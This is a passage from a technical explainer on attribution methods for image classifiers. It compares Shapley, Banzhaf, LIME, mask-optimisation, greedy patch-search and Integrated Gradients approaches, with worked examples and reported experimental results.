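Banzhaf values and LIME were harder. Covert and colleagues computed near-exact scores for 100 images, using a million coalitions per image, and compared the norms of the score vectors (the square root of the sum of the squared scores). Banzhaf and LIME attributions had smaller norms than Shapley values. Most were close to zero, with a long tail of much larger ones.

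This spread interfered with training. A few images with large scores dominate the squared error, so an explainer can reach a low error by fitting those images and predicting roughly zero for the rest. For both Banzhaf values and LIME, the explainer had a lower squared error than its noisy targets, but within each image its scores correlated less well with the exact scores than the targets did. It therefore ranked the patches less accurately, and the ranking is usually what people want from an attribution.

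Covert and colleagues then rescaled each target vector to a norm of 1, so that every image counted equally. The Banzhaf explainer now had higher correlations than its noisy targets, although its squared error was also higher. Its scores had the correct sign about as often as the targets did. For LIME, the correlations improved modestly, mainly when the targets were noisiest. But the rescaled targets were no longer right on average. The correct factor depends on the exact scores, which are unknown, so they had to use the norm of the noisy vector instead.

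They attribute the more consistent scale of Shapley values partly to the *efficiency axiom*, which requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output for the full image and the output with nothing visible:

$$\sum_{i \in D} \phi_i = v(D) - v(\varnothing)$$

Shapley values have this property because they average over all orders of revealing the patches, and the changes in output add up to the same total in every order. Suppose we reveal the patches one by one and record the change in output at each step. When we sum these changes, every intermediate output is added once and subtracted once, so only v(D) − v(∅) remains. Shapley values therefore divide the whole change in output among the patches, however flat the curve is.

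Because Shapley values sum to v(D) − v(∅), their norm also has a lower limit. Scores with a fixed sum have the smallest norm when they are all equal, so the norm for 196 patches is at least |v(D) − v(∅)| / 14. If the probability of "dog" is 0.98 for the full image and 0.10 for an empty one, the norm is at least about 0.063. Banzhaf values have no such limit. In the worked example, their norms are about 7 × 10^−11, 0.43 and 0.79 for the three rows of the table, compared with 0.13, 0.58 and 0.13 for the Shapley values.

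The sums of the other scores vary just as widely. Leave-one-out scores sum to 0, 3 and 0, and Banzhaf values sum to 5 × 10^−10, 0.75 and 6.2, although the output rises from 0 to 1 in every case.

Covert and colleagues explain the small norms as the worked example does. LIME and Banzhaf values focus on coalitions with roughly half of the patches, where marginal contributions are often near zero if the prediction is saturated. They rely on earlier removal experiments for the claim that images with large objects behave this way. They don't show that the images with small Banzhaf norms are the ones whose output is still flat with half the patches removed, which would be the most direct test. The explanation is plausible, but small norms could also come from a classifier that is unsure about the full image, or from positive and negative contributions that cancel.

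Cancellation can affect Shapley values too. Naudot and colleagues describe a game with three features in which the value is 1 for every coalition except the empty and the full one, where it is 0. Each feature raises the value when added to the empty coalition and lowers it when added to the other two features, and all the Banzhaf values are zero. The Shapley values are also zero, because symmetry makes them equal and efficiency makes them sum to zero. Naudot and colleagues show that if adding a feature never lowers the output, and the output isn't constant, at least one feature gets a nonzero Banzhaf and Shapley value. This guarantee is of little practical use, because a score of 9 × 10^−12 satisfies it.

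### The cost of covering every size

Shapley values require many more model runs than the 197 required for leave-one-out. In the worked example with m = 60 and t = 6, a single random order gives the full score of 1 to one object patch and 0 to the other 59. On average, it takes about 280 orders for every object patch to score at least once. Estimating each patch's Shapley value of 1/60 with a typical error of 10% would take about 5,900 orders, or more than a million runs if we evaluate the model after every patch.

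KernelSHAP, the sampling method that Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, uses a regression instead. It finds the numbers a_0, ..., a_n that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S) \Big( v(S) - a_0 - \sum_{i \in S} a_i \Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

If the regression includes every coalition, a_1 to a_n are exactly the Shapley values. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the fit must match the outputs for both, which enforces efficiency. LIME solves the same kind of regression with different weights. In KernelSHAP, the coalitions of size 1 together have about 49 times the weight of those of size 98. In practice, KernelSHAP samples coalitions according to these weights and fits the regression to that sample.

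The sample has to be large. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 model evaluations per image to converge on vision transformers. Paired sampling, which evaluates each coalition together with its complement, speeds up convergence, but a full run still took between 30 minutes and two hours per image, or roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million evaluations. The public SHAP software uses 2,440 samples by default for 196 features, so its default output for such a model is probably very noisy.

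Their remedy was an explainer network, trained without any Shapley values as targets. For each training image, they sampled coalitions with KernelSHAP's weights and penalised the explainer by

$$\Big( v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \hat\phi_i \Big)^2$$

where the φ̂_i are its predicted scores. After each prediction, they adjusted the scores to satisfy efficiency. They also proved that the explainer's average error, measured as the distance between its scores and the exact Shapley values, is at most

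$$\sqrt{2 H_{n-1} (L - L^*)}$$

Here L is the explainer's average penalty, L* is the penalty for the exact Shapley values, and H_{n−1} is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(n−1), about 5.9 for 196 patches. The bound shows that reducing the penalty is a sound way to train the explainer. It is less useful for checking a finished explainer, because L* is generally above zero and computing it requires the exact Shapley values.

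The trained explainer took about 10 milliseconds per image on ImageNette, compared with 0.8 seconds for leave-one-out and 8 seconds for RISE. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to reach the same accuracy, or 40,000 with paired sampling. The explainer's scores are approximate; they correlated with the converged values at nearly 0.8 for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for other classes. These comparisons used only 100 images because the converged values took so much computation.

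Training took 0.8 days for ImageNette and 2.5 days for the X-rays in MURA. KernelSHAP takes about as long as the ImageNette training to converge for 10 to 40 images, so an explainer saves time on a whole dataset but isn't worth training for a single photograph.

The noisy-target approach of *Stochastic Amortization* is simpler and about as accurate for the same amount of computation. With targets from only 512 KernelSHAP samples per image, Covert and colleagues obtained an explainer about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples. But the noise has to average out to zero. SGD-Shapley had the lowest squared error of the three estimators they tested, but its errors are systematic. As a result, explainers trained on its estimates were worse than the estimates.

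### Do the axioms suit explanations?

The uniqueness theorem is one reason to pay this price. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that it justifies the use of Shapley values. They list three axioms for dividing the total among the players:

- symmetry, which gives players with identical contributions the same score;
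- dummy, which gives a player that never contributes a score of zero;
- additivity, which makes the scores for the sum of two games equal to the sum of the scores for each game.

Other ways of dividing the total satisfy any two of these, so the Shapley value is unique only if all three are really desirable.

One of their arguments bears directly on redundancy. Suppose a model uses features A and B, and someone adds a feature C that is always identical to B. The three-feature model gives the same predictions on all real data, but A's score can change. With two features, it is

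$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

and with three features, when the value function takes account of the link between B and C, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. This is because in a random order, A comes before both copies only a third of the time.

Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of A and B is visible. Adding C, a copy of B, lowers A's score from 1/2 to 1/3. If the output is 1 only when both A and B are visible, adding the copy raises A's score from 1/2 to 2/3. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different scores, for example if B is a protected attribute and C is a permitted one that matches it perfectly.

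A grid of patches raises the same problem. If we divide the object in the worked example into 240 smaller patches instead of 60, and the classifier still needs a tenth of them, each patch's score falls from 1/60 to 1/240. Adding up the scores over the object removes the effect here, because the total is 1 in both cases, but this doesn't always work. In the example where A and B are both necessary, B scores 1/2 without a copy, while B and its copy together score only 1/3. Scores for whole groups and the Owen value, which divides credit between groups before dividing it within them, address the problem more thoroughly.

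Kumar and colleagues discuss another reply, in which Frye and colleagues use causal knowledge. If B causes C, one can average only over orders in which B comes before C, so that C, the copy, gets nothing and A's score stays the same. Kumar and colleagues object that the explanation then depends on how much the analyst knows about the causes, which they consider a serious limitation.

Kumar and colleagues' other main objection concerns the value function. Suppose a feature has no effect on the model's output but is correlated with one that does. If we fill in hidden features with values that are likely given the visible ones, the irrelevant feature can get credit, because seeing it changes the likely values of the other. Some people want this, since it can expose a stand-in for a protected attribute, while others find it paradoxical. If we instead draw the hidden values independently of the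 visible ones, the irrelevant feature gets no credit, but the model has to process impossible inputs. In their example, a model has features X1, X2 and their product X3. Replacing X3 alone produces inputs in which X3 is almost never the product of X1 and X2, and the model learned nothing about such inputs in training.

They also cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look fair. This objection is strong, but it applies to any score computed from partial inputs, including LIME and leave-one-out. It is a reason to choose the value function carefully, but not a reason to prefer one coalition size.

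Kumar and colleagues conclude that people should use Shapley values only in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. The saturated photograph may be one of them. A patch's Shapley value measures how much adding that patch changes the output, on average, when patches are added in a random order. This measure is precise and useful even when the output is flat near the full image, but it may not be what the user wanted to know.

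### Equal weight is not always best

Kwon and Zou accept the idea of averaging over coalition sizes but doubt that all sizes deserve the same weight. They judge a ranking of features by how quickly its top features recover the prediction. If I_k is the set of the k highest-ranked features by absolute score, the measure is

$$\text{AUP} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big| f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_{I_k} = x_{I_k}] \big|$$

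where f(x) is the prediction and the expectation is the best guess at it from the features in I_k alone. Lower is better.

They began with linear models and correlated Gaussian features, for which they could derive every Δ_j exactly. With two features, there were always some inputs for which the Shapley value ranked the less informative feature first, and these inputs became more common as the correlation grew. With 100 features, leave-one-out recovered the prediction faster than the Shapley value, which was faster than Δ_1, the contribution of a feature added to the empty set.

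This is the reverse of the saturated photograph, where leave-one-out fails completely. The results differ because a linear model never saturates, so removing a feature from the full input still changes the output. Δ_1 also credits a feature for everything it predicts about the other 99, which blurs the differences between features when they are all correlated.

But leave-one-out was also the hardest to estimate accurately. Kwon and Zou therefore proposed WeightedSHAP, which tries several sets of weights on the coalition sizes and keeps the one that scores best on a measure the user chooses. The results below are for 100 features with a correlation of 0.6.

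| Score | AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

They then tested WeightedSHAP on four regression and four classification datasets, using gradient-boosted decision trees as the models to explain and 13 candidate sets of weights. On all eight, it recovered the predictions faster than the Shapley value as features were added. On the airfoil dataset, its top ten features gave a mean squared error of 0.53. On a fraud dataset, its top 14 gave an area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of classification accuracy, of 0.995. The Shapley ranking did not reach either level with any number of features. On the fraud data, estimating the marginal contributions took 20.7 seconds per example, and choosing the weights added only 0.18 seconds.

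WeightedSHAP's advantage on AUP is partly built in. Equal weights are among the 13 candidates, and the method picks the one with the lowest AUP, so it can't do worse than the Shapley value on that measure. The gains in squared error and classification accuracy are better evidence, though both measures also favor rankings whose top features recover the prediction. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution and that other users may want other weights. Their only image experiment used a few handwritten digits, which they chose because the two methods differed strongly on them. In one, WeightedSHAP highlighted the final stroke that distinguishes a nine from a zero, which the Shapley value missed.

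Learned weights could help with saturated photographs. In the worked example with m = 60 and t = 6, an object patch's average contribution is highest, at about 0.2, when it is about the seventeenth patch to appear. Weights concentrated around that position would give each object patch about twelve times its Shapley value and keep the background at zero. But the best position depends on the object and the classifier, so weights chosen for one photograph could fail on another.

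Kwon and Zou's method drops the efficiency axiom. They argue that this matters little because multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change their order. That is true within one image, but comparing patch scores between images requires a consistent scale. The results in *Stochastic Amortization* suggest that a consistent scale is also useful in practice, at least for training an explainer.

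### Noise and the case for half-size coalitions

The Banzhaf value has its own advantage, which is clearest in data valuation. There, the players are training examples instead of patches, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S. Data Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou) scores training examples with Shapley values, and Data Banzhaf (Wang and Jia, 2023) uses Banzhaf values instead. Training involves random choices, so two models trained on the same examples can differ in accuracy, and every v(S) is noisy.

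A short calculation shows why equal weight for all coalitions helps. Suppose each v(S) has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, and the score of player i averages its marginal contributions with weights w_S that sum to 1. The variance of the score's error is then

$$2\sigma^2 \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} w_S^2$$

which is smallest when all the weights are equal, as they are in the Banzhaf value. With 196 players, the standard deviation of the error is 1.41σ for leave-one-out, about 0.01σ for the Shapley value and σ/2^97 for the Banzhaf value. Nearly all of the Shapley value's error comes from four outputs, those for the empty coalition, the full one, player i alone and everyone except i, because each of them has a weight of 1/196.

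These figures assume that every coalition is evaluated, which is impossible for 196 players, but the Banzhaf value keeps some of its advantage with a realistic sample. Wang and Jia's estimator, which Covert and colleagues also used for images, takes the mean output of the sampled coalitions that include player i and subtracts the mean output of those that don't, so each evaluation contributes to every player's score. With a million evaluations, random errors in v(S) add an error of about 0.002σ to each Banzhaf value, compared with about 0.02σ for each Shapley value estimated from random orders.

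The argument is weaker for image attribution. A trained classifier always gives the same output for the same visible patches and the same grey filling, so σ is zero unless the removed patches get random replacements. A classifier's errors on partial images are systematic, so averaging doesn't remove them.

Low noise also helps only if the score is large enough to measure. With m = 60 and t = 30, the Banzhaf value of an object patch is six times its Shapley value and has a tenth of the noise, so it is the better choice. With t = 6, an error of 0.002σ is far larger than the Banzhaf value of 9 × 10^−12 unless σ is negligible, while the Shapley value of 1/60 remains measurable. A few random removal orders, at 197 model runs each, are enough to show which case a photograph resembles before anyone uses 100,000 runs to estimate its scores.

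## Finding groups of patches that matter together

Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values all give one number per patch, but a saturated prediction depends on which patches are visible together. An alternative is to search for a set of patches that decides the prediction. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines two kinds of set. The *smallest sufficient region* is the smallest part of the image that gives a confident classification on its own. The *smallest destroying region* is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification.

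In the threshold example, any t of the object's m patches are sufficient for the prediction. To destroy it, we have to remove at least m − t + 1 of them, so that at most t − 1 remain.

| Object patches m | Needed t | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest destroying set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 6 | 55 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 31 |

The two sizes always add up to m + 1, so a large, redundant object has a small sufficient set and a large destroying set. The top row has about 50 million sufficient sets of six patches and about 5.5 million destroying sets of 55.

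Dabkowski and Gal show the same pattern in a photograph of seals. The sufficient region was very small and contained parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier was over 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover the evidence for every seal.

The destroying set can also be the smaller one. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, with masks that can change individual pixels, removing the evidence for a class generally took fewer pixels than preserving it. One possible reason is that changing a few scattered pixels can damage every part of an object, whereas a sufficient set has to keep some part intact. The threshold example doesn't cover this case because it only allows the removal of whole patches.

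### Optimised masks

Nobody can test all 2^196 sets of patches. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, made the problem suitable for gradient methods by replacing the set with a mask M. The mask gives every pixel a value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and intermediate values remove it partially. If v(M) is the output for the masked image, their "preservation game" looks for a small region to keep:

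$$\min_M \; \lambda \|M\|_1 - v(M)$$

Here ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, and λ sets the price of keeping a pixel. The "deletion game" looks for a small region to remove, so it charges for removed pixels and tries to lower the output:

$$\min_M \; \lambda \|1 - M\|_1 + v(M)$$

In practice, a third term penalises irregular masks. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) point out that the output, the area and the smoothness have no common unit, so the weights have no clear meaning. Suppose that keeping 5% of an image gives a class score of 9 and keeping 20% gives a score of 10. If λ multiplies the fraction kept, the method selects the larger region when λ is below about 6.7 and the smaller one when it is above, and nothing about the classifier determines which λ to use.

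Their solution was to fix the area. For each fraction a of the image, they look for the smooth mask of that size with the highest output, and then take the smallest area that does as well as the full image:

$$M_a = \arg\max_{M \text{ smooth},\ \text{area } a} v(M), \qquad a^* = \min\{a : v(M_a) \ge v(D)\}$$

They call the mask for a* an *extremal perturbation*. To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values from lowest to highest and compare them with a list of zeros and ones in the right proportions. For a = 0.1, the first 90% of the sorted values should be 0 and the rest 1. They penalize the squared difference so heavily that the sorted values have to match the list almost exactly.

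To keep the mask smooth, the method optimises a coarser mask and spreads each of its values over the surrounding pixels. Ordinary smoothing averages neighbouring values, which would leave few pixels fully visible. The method uses a soft maximum instead, so a value of 1 in the coarse mask stays close to 1 in the final mask, and the final mask still changes gradually.

By definition, no smooth mask smaller than an extremal perturbation matches the full image's score. This guarantee is weaker in practice because gradient ascent on a deep network may miss the best mask, and Fong and colleagues tried only six mask areas between 5% and 80% of the image.

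They also found that, for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the optimised region grew towards area a*. In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it, and blurring about 20% lowered the score to roughly that of a completely blurred image. The similar sizes of the sufficient and destroying regions suggest that the evidence was concentrated in one part of the picture.

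### Masks that fool the classifier

An optimiser can also succeed without finding any evidence. In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph "tabby cat", but a mask with barely visible variations completely changed the prediction, although the cat looked the same to a person. Such a mask is *adversarial*, meaning it exploits the classifier's sensitivity to particular tiny patterns, and it doesn't show which part of the cat matters.

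Smooth masks make these patterns harder to produce, and so does replacing the removed pixels with a blurred copy of the image instead of a constant colour. Dabkowski and Gal also trained a separate network to produce the masks, on the grounds that a network that has to handle many images is less likely to find a trick that works on only one of them. During training, they switched at random between blur and a noisy random colour, so the network couldn't rely on one kind of replacement. The network minimises

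$$\lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(M) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{AV}(M) - \log v(M) + \lambda_3\, v(1-M)^{\lambda_4}$$

where TV(M) adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values and AV(M) is the mask's average value. The third term rewards a region that is sufficient, and the fourth rewards one whose removal destroys the prediction.

For a redundant object, the fourth term determines the size of the mask. With m = 60 and t = 6, a region must contain 55 patches to preserve the prediction when kept and destroy it when removed, although six patches would be enough to preserve it. A mask that covers a whole object therefore doesn't show that the classifier needs all of it. The need for such large regions may explain why the masks follow objects so closely. When Dabkowski and Gal used the masks to locate objects in ImageNet, the error rate was 36.7% for a ResNet-50 classifier, close to the 34.3%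 of a method trained on object locations.

Another check is to show the region to a different network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, did this with iGOS++, an optimised-mask method, on a 28 by 28 grid. They revealed the regions gradually and measured the second network's average confidence, scaled from 0 for fully blurred images to 1 for unblurred ones. Newer networks scored around 0.8 on each other's regions. These coarser regions transferred much better than the single pixels that Carter and colleagues tested, so they probably contain ordinary evidence.

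### Choosing patches that add something new

A simpler search builds the set one patch at a time. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, argue that choosing the patches with the highest Shapley values works poorly because those patches often carry the same information. In their example, the value of a set of numbers is the sum of its distinct members. For the numbers 8, 8 and 3, each 8 has a Shapley value of 4 and the 3 has a Shapley value of 3. Choosing the top two therefore gives both 8s, which are worth 8 together, while an 8 and the 3 are worth 11.

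Their method, MoXI, corrects for the overlap with an *interaction*, which measures how much more or less two players contribute together than separately. If S is the set of patches chosen so far and b is a candidate, MoXI adds the candidate's own contribution to an empty image and its interaction with S:

$$\underbrace{v(b) - v(\varnothing)}_{\text{own contribution}} + \underbrace{v(S \cup \{b\}) - v(S) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)}_{\text{interaction}} = v(S \cup \{b\}) - v(S)$$

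Once the set contains one 8, the other 8 adds nothing, because its interaction of −8 with the first cancels its contribution of 8. The 3 has no interaction with the first 8, so it adds 3.

Most of the terms cancel, so MoXI only has to try each remaining patch and keep the one that gives the highest output. MoXI doesn't compute the usual Shapley values. Sumiyasu and colleagues admit the algorithm seems trivial in hindsight. To find a destroying set, it starts from the full image and repeatedly takes out the patch whose removal lowers the output most.

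The tests of MoXI used 1,000 ImageNet images that a small vision transformer classified correctly. With only 4% of each image visible, or about eight patches, the transformer classified 90% of the images correctly when MoXI chose the patches and 25% when the patches were those with the highest Shapley values. Accuracy was 4% with attention rollout and 2% with Grad-CAM, two methods that use the model's internal activations. In the deletion test, hiding the 10% of patches that MoXI chose lowered accuracy to 16%, compared with about 79% for attention rollout and Grad-CAM.

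This comparison favours MoXI, because it chooses each patch by its effect on the output, which is nearly what the test measures. MoXI also used separate orders for insertion and deletion, while the other methods had to use the same order for both. The Shapley values were estimated with a sample size of only 200, so noise could explain some of their poor result. MoXI's search may also have found combinations of patches that score well but carry little ordinary evidence, as the pixel searches of Carter and colleagues did.

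On a sample of 100 images, MoXI needed a median of six patches to produce the correct class and ten removals to produce a wrong one. Ten is far fewer than the 55 in the threshold example, probably in part because the removal search stops as soon as any of the other 999 classes overtakes the correct one. For a photograph of one terrier breed, it stops even if the model predicts another terrier breed. The insertion search can also stop when the correct class leads with a very low probability, and the prediction may change again if more patches are added. Sumiyasu and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a minimum confidence.

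Finding six patches takes about 1,200 model runs, and the insertion search was about 30 times faster than the Shapley estimates it was compared with. But a greedy search can get stuck where the output is flat. In the threshold example with t = 6, none of the first five patches changes the output, so MoXI has no basis for choosing them. Deletion is worse, because the first 54 removals of object patches don't change the output. The method works on real classifiers because their outputs usually change a little with each patch.

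### Searching for what an object detector uses

An object detector has to find the objects in a picture as well as name them, so its output is a list of boxes with class probabilities. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, extend the greedy search to detectors with a method called VX-CODE. To explain one detection, they need a value function that compares it with the boxes the detector proposes when only the patches in S are visible:

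$$v(S) = \max_{(L,P)} \; \mathrm{IoU}(L^x, L) \cdot \frac{P^x \cdot P}{\|P^x\|\,\|P\|}$$

L^x is the box of the original detection and P^x contains its class probabilities. L and P are the same quantities for a new proposal. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The fraction is 1 if the class probabilities are proportional and smaller otherwise. A patch can therefore matter by helping to identify the object or to place the box.

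VX-CODE can also choose r patches together at each step, which helps when no single patch changes the output much. In a picture of a mug, the search found the rim and the handle early with r = 2 but missed them with r = 1. The number of combinations grows quickly, so Yamauchi and colleagues combine only the 30 patches with the largest individual effects, and only until they have chosen a tenth of the patches. For r = 2, these limits reduced the time per detection from 768 to 96 seconds. But a patch that matters only in combination with others may not be among the 30.

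They tested VX-CODE on 1,000 detections from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, using a transformer-based detector called DETR. As patches were added in VX-CODE's order, the detector's output averaged 0.904 with r = 1, compared with 0.871 for the best earlier method. As patches were removed, it averaged 0.053, compared with 0.114. Raising r to 3 changed these averages only to 0.909 and 0.052, so most of the gain came from the one-patch search. With another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the PASCAL VOC dataset, VX-CODE was worse than the best earlier method at insertion even with r = 3 (0.850 against 0.890), but much better at deletion.

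Testing a detector with a known bias gives more direct evidence. Yamauchi and colleagues trained a detector on images of which 70% had a square marker just outside the object's box, so it learned to rely on both the marker and the object. In their example, VX-CODE highlighted both, while two other methods highlighted only the marker. Insertion and deletion can also select different patches for the same detection. For a surfboard, insertion selected the board and some of the sea, while deletion selected only the board. The sea helps complete a small set of patches sufficient for the detection, but removing it weakens the detection less than removing more of the board.

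### Owen values and the choice of groups

We can also decide on the groups in advance and remove them as units. The Owen value does this, and it can use a whole hierarchy of groups. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, use a binary tree that splits the image into two regions, each of those into two more, and so on. If region T splits into T₁ and T₂, and patch i lies in T₁, its score is

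$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1)$$

where Q is the set of patches outside T that are already visible. The formula gives equal weight to the cases in which T₂ is completely visible and completely hidden. When it reaches a region that it can't split further, it adds that whole region to Q and divides the change in output equally among its patches.

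This reduces saturation because half of the weight goes to cases where an entire half of the image is missing. Suppose a tree divides 256 patches into equal halves at every level. The regions that split off on the path to the ear contain 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1 patch, and each is visible with probability one half. Each total from 0 to 255 visible patches comes from exactly one combination of these regions, so all totals are equally likely. The Owen value for this tree gives every coalition size the same weight, as the Shapley value does, but it needs only 256 coalitions per patch instead of 2^255.

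The drawback is that the scores depend on the tree. Suppose a classifier can recognise the dog from any one of the ear, the nose and the tail. The Shapley value of each is 1/3. If the tree first separates the tail from the head and then splits the head into ear and nose, the tail scores 1/2 and the other two score 1/4 each. If the tree groups the ear with the tail instead, the nose scores 1/2, even though the classifier is the same.

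The tree matters even more if the splitting stops early. Suppose the dog, with m = 60 and t = 6, is in the centre of the photograph, with 15 of its patches in each quarter. If we split the image only into quarters, each quarter scores 1/4 and every patch scores 1/196, including the carpet patches. A tree whose first split separates the dog from the background gives each dog patch 1/60 and each carpet patch zero.

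SHAP's standard explainer for images builds a tree of regions by repeatedly halving rectangles, regardless of what the picture shows. Rashid and colleagues base the tree on the picture's content. Starting from single pixels, they repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions whose union has the lowest product of colour variation, area and the square root of the perimeter. They then work down from the top of the tree, always splitting the region with the highest total score, until they reach a fixed number of model runs. This rule may never split a region whose positive and negative contributions cancel.

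Their method generally did better than rectangles in seven experiments on different models and datasets. In a separate study, 20 participants each ranked the maps for four images. The method came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and rectangles in 6%. But people may prefer maps with neat outlines, which come from the colours in the photograph. If the splitting stopped at the whole dog, the outline would look just as neat even if the classifier used only the dog's nose.

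### How many sufficient sets does an image have?

Jiang and colleagues counted sufficient sets for 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet images. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid and looked for *minimal sufficient explanations*, sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the full image's class probability but fall below that level if any patch is removed. Their beam search keeps only the five most promising candidates at each step, so it can't find every set, and the counts are lower than the true numbers.

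The networks had between about 7 and 13 such sets per image on average, with 5.5 to 8.8 patches in each.

Jiang and colleagues also counted the smaller subsets that kept at least half of the original probability. They call networks with many such subsets *compositional*. The confidence of these networks falls gradually as patches are removed. *Disjunctive* networks rely on one of several small sets, and their confidence falls quickly when a set is incomplete. Ordinary transformers were more compositional, while most convolutional networks, and transformers trained to imitate them, were more disjunctive.

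The difference arises only partly because larger sets have more subsets to count. Jiang and colleagues trained two versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, that differed only in how they rescale their internal activations. The version with layer normalisation, which rescales across channels, had about 3,090 of these subsets per image, while the version with batch normalisation, which treats each channel separately, had 673. Their minimal sets were almost the same size (6.6 and 6.5 patches).

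These results used blurred replacements. Repeating the search with grey ones changed the numbers considerably:

| Network | Sets per image, blur / grey | Patches per set, blur / grey | Subsets keeping half the probability, blur / grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 6.8 / 6.6 | 7.3 / 7.7 | 297 / 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 10.3 / 9.4 | 6.1 / 7.0 | 5,360 / 769 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 / 10.0 | 8.0 / 7.0 | 7,268 / 1,374 |
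| LeViT-256 (transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network) | 12.6 / 11.0 | 5.5 / 6.3 | 254 / 235 |

Swin-T still has more of these subsets than ResNet50, but the ratio falls from about 24 to 6. Swin-T needs larger sets than ResNet50 with blur but smaller ones with grey. The number and size of the sufficient sets therefore depend on both the classifier and the replacement.

### What a single heatmap leaves out

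A heatmap of one sufficient set shows one way to reach the prediction and makes the other patches look irrelevant. A heatmap of average contributions includes all the sets but doesn't show which patches belong together. Suppose one classifier recognises a dog when the ear and nose are both visible, or when the tail and paw are. Another needs at least one of the ear and nose, and at least one of the tail and paw. In both classifiers, each of the four parts has a leave-one-out score of 0, a Banzhaf value of 3/8 and a Shapley value of 1/4, so each method produces the same heatmap for both. But if we show only the ear and nose, the first classifier recognises the dog and the second doesn't. Listing the minimal sufficient sets would distinguish the classifiers, because the first has two such sets and the second has four.

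## Saturated gradients and integration from a baseline

The methods described so far run the model on inputs with parts missing. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, so it requires no removal, and one backward pass gives it for every pixel. But it describes the output only for inputs very close to the image. If the output is flat there, a pixel's gradient is zero, however much the model relies on that pixel.

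Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input and one ReLU, a common network unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but replacing x with a baseline value of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Removal reveals the effect of x here because the baseline lies outside the flat region.

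With two redundant features, removing one of them fails too. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of 0 for both features. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network that computes this function. The gradient is zero for both features because their sum, 2, is well above the cap of 1. Leave-one-out also gives zero to both, since either feature alone keeps the output at 1. But removing both lowers it to 0.

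### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and gradually fades in the real input x. It averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

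The model receives the baseline at α = 0 and the full input at α = 1. In the two-feature example, both features equal α and the output is min(1, 2α). Each gradient is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so each feature's score is 1/2. The Shapley values are also 1/2, because whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1, and each is first in half of the orders.

The scores have a property called *completeness*:

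$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

It is the counterpart of the efficiency axiom for Shapley values, and it follows from the chain rule. At any point on the path, the output changes with α at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. The proof requires a continuous function. If the output jumps from 0 to 1, as in the simplified dog classifier, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so its integral doesn't include the jump. Most image networks are continuous, so this is rarely a problem.

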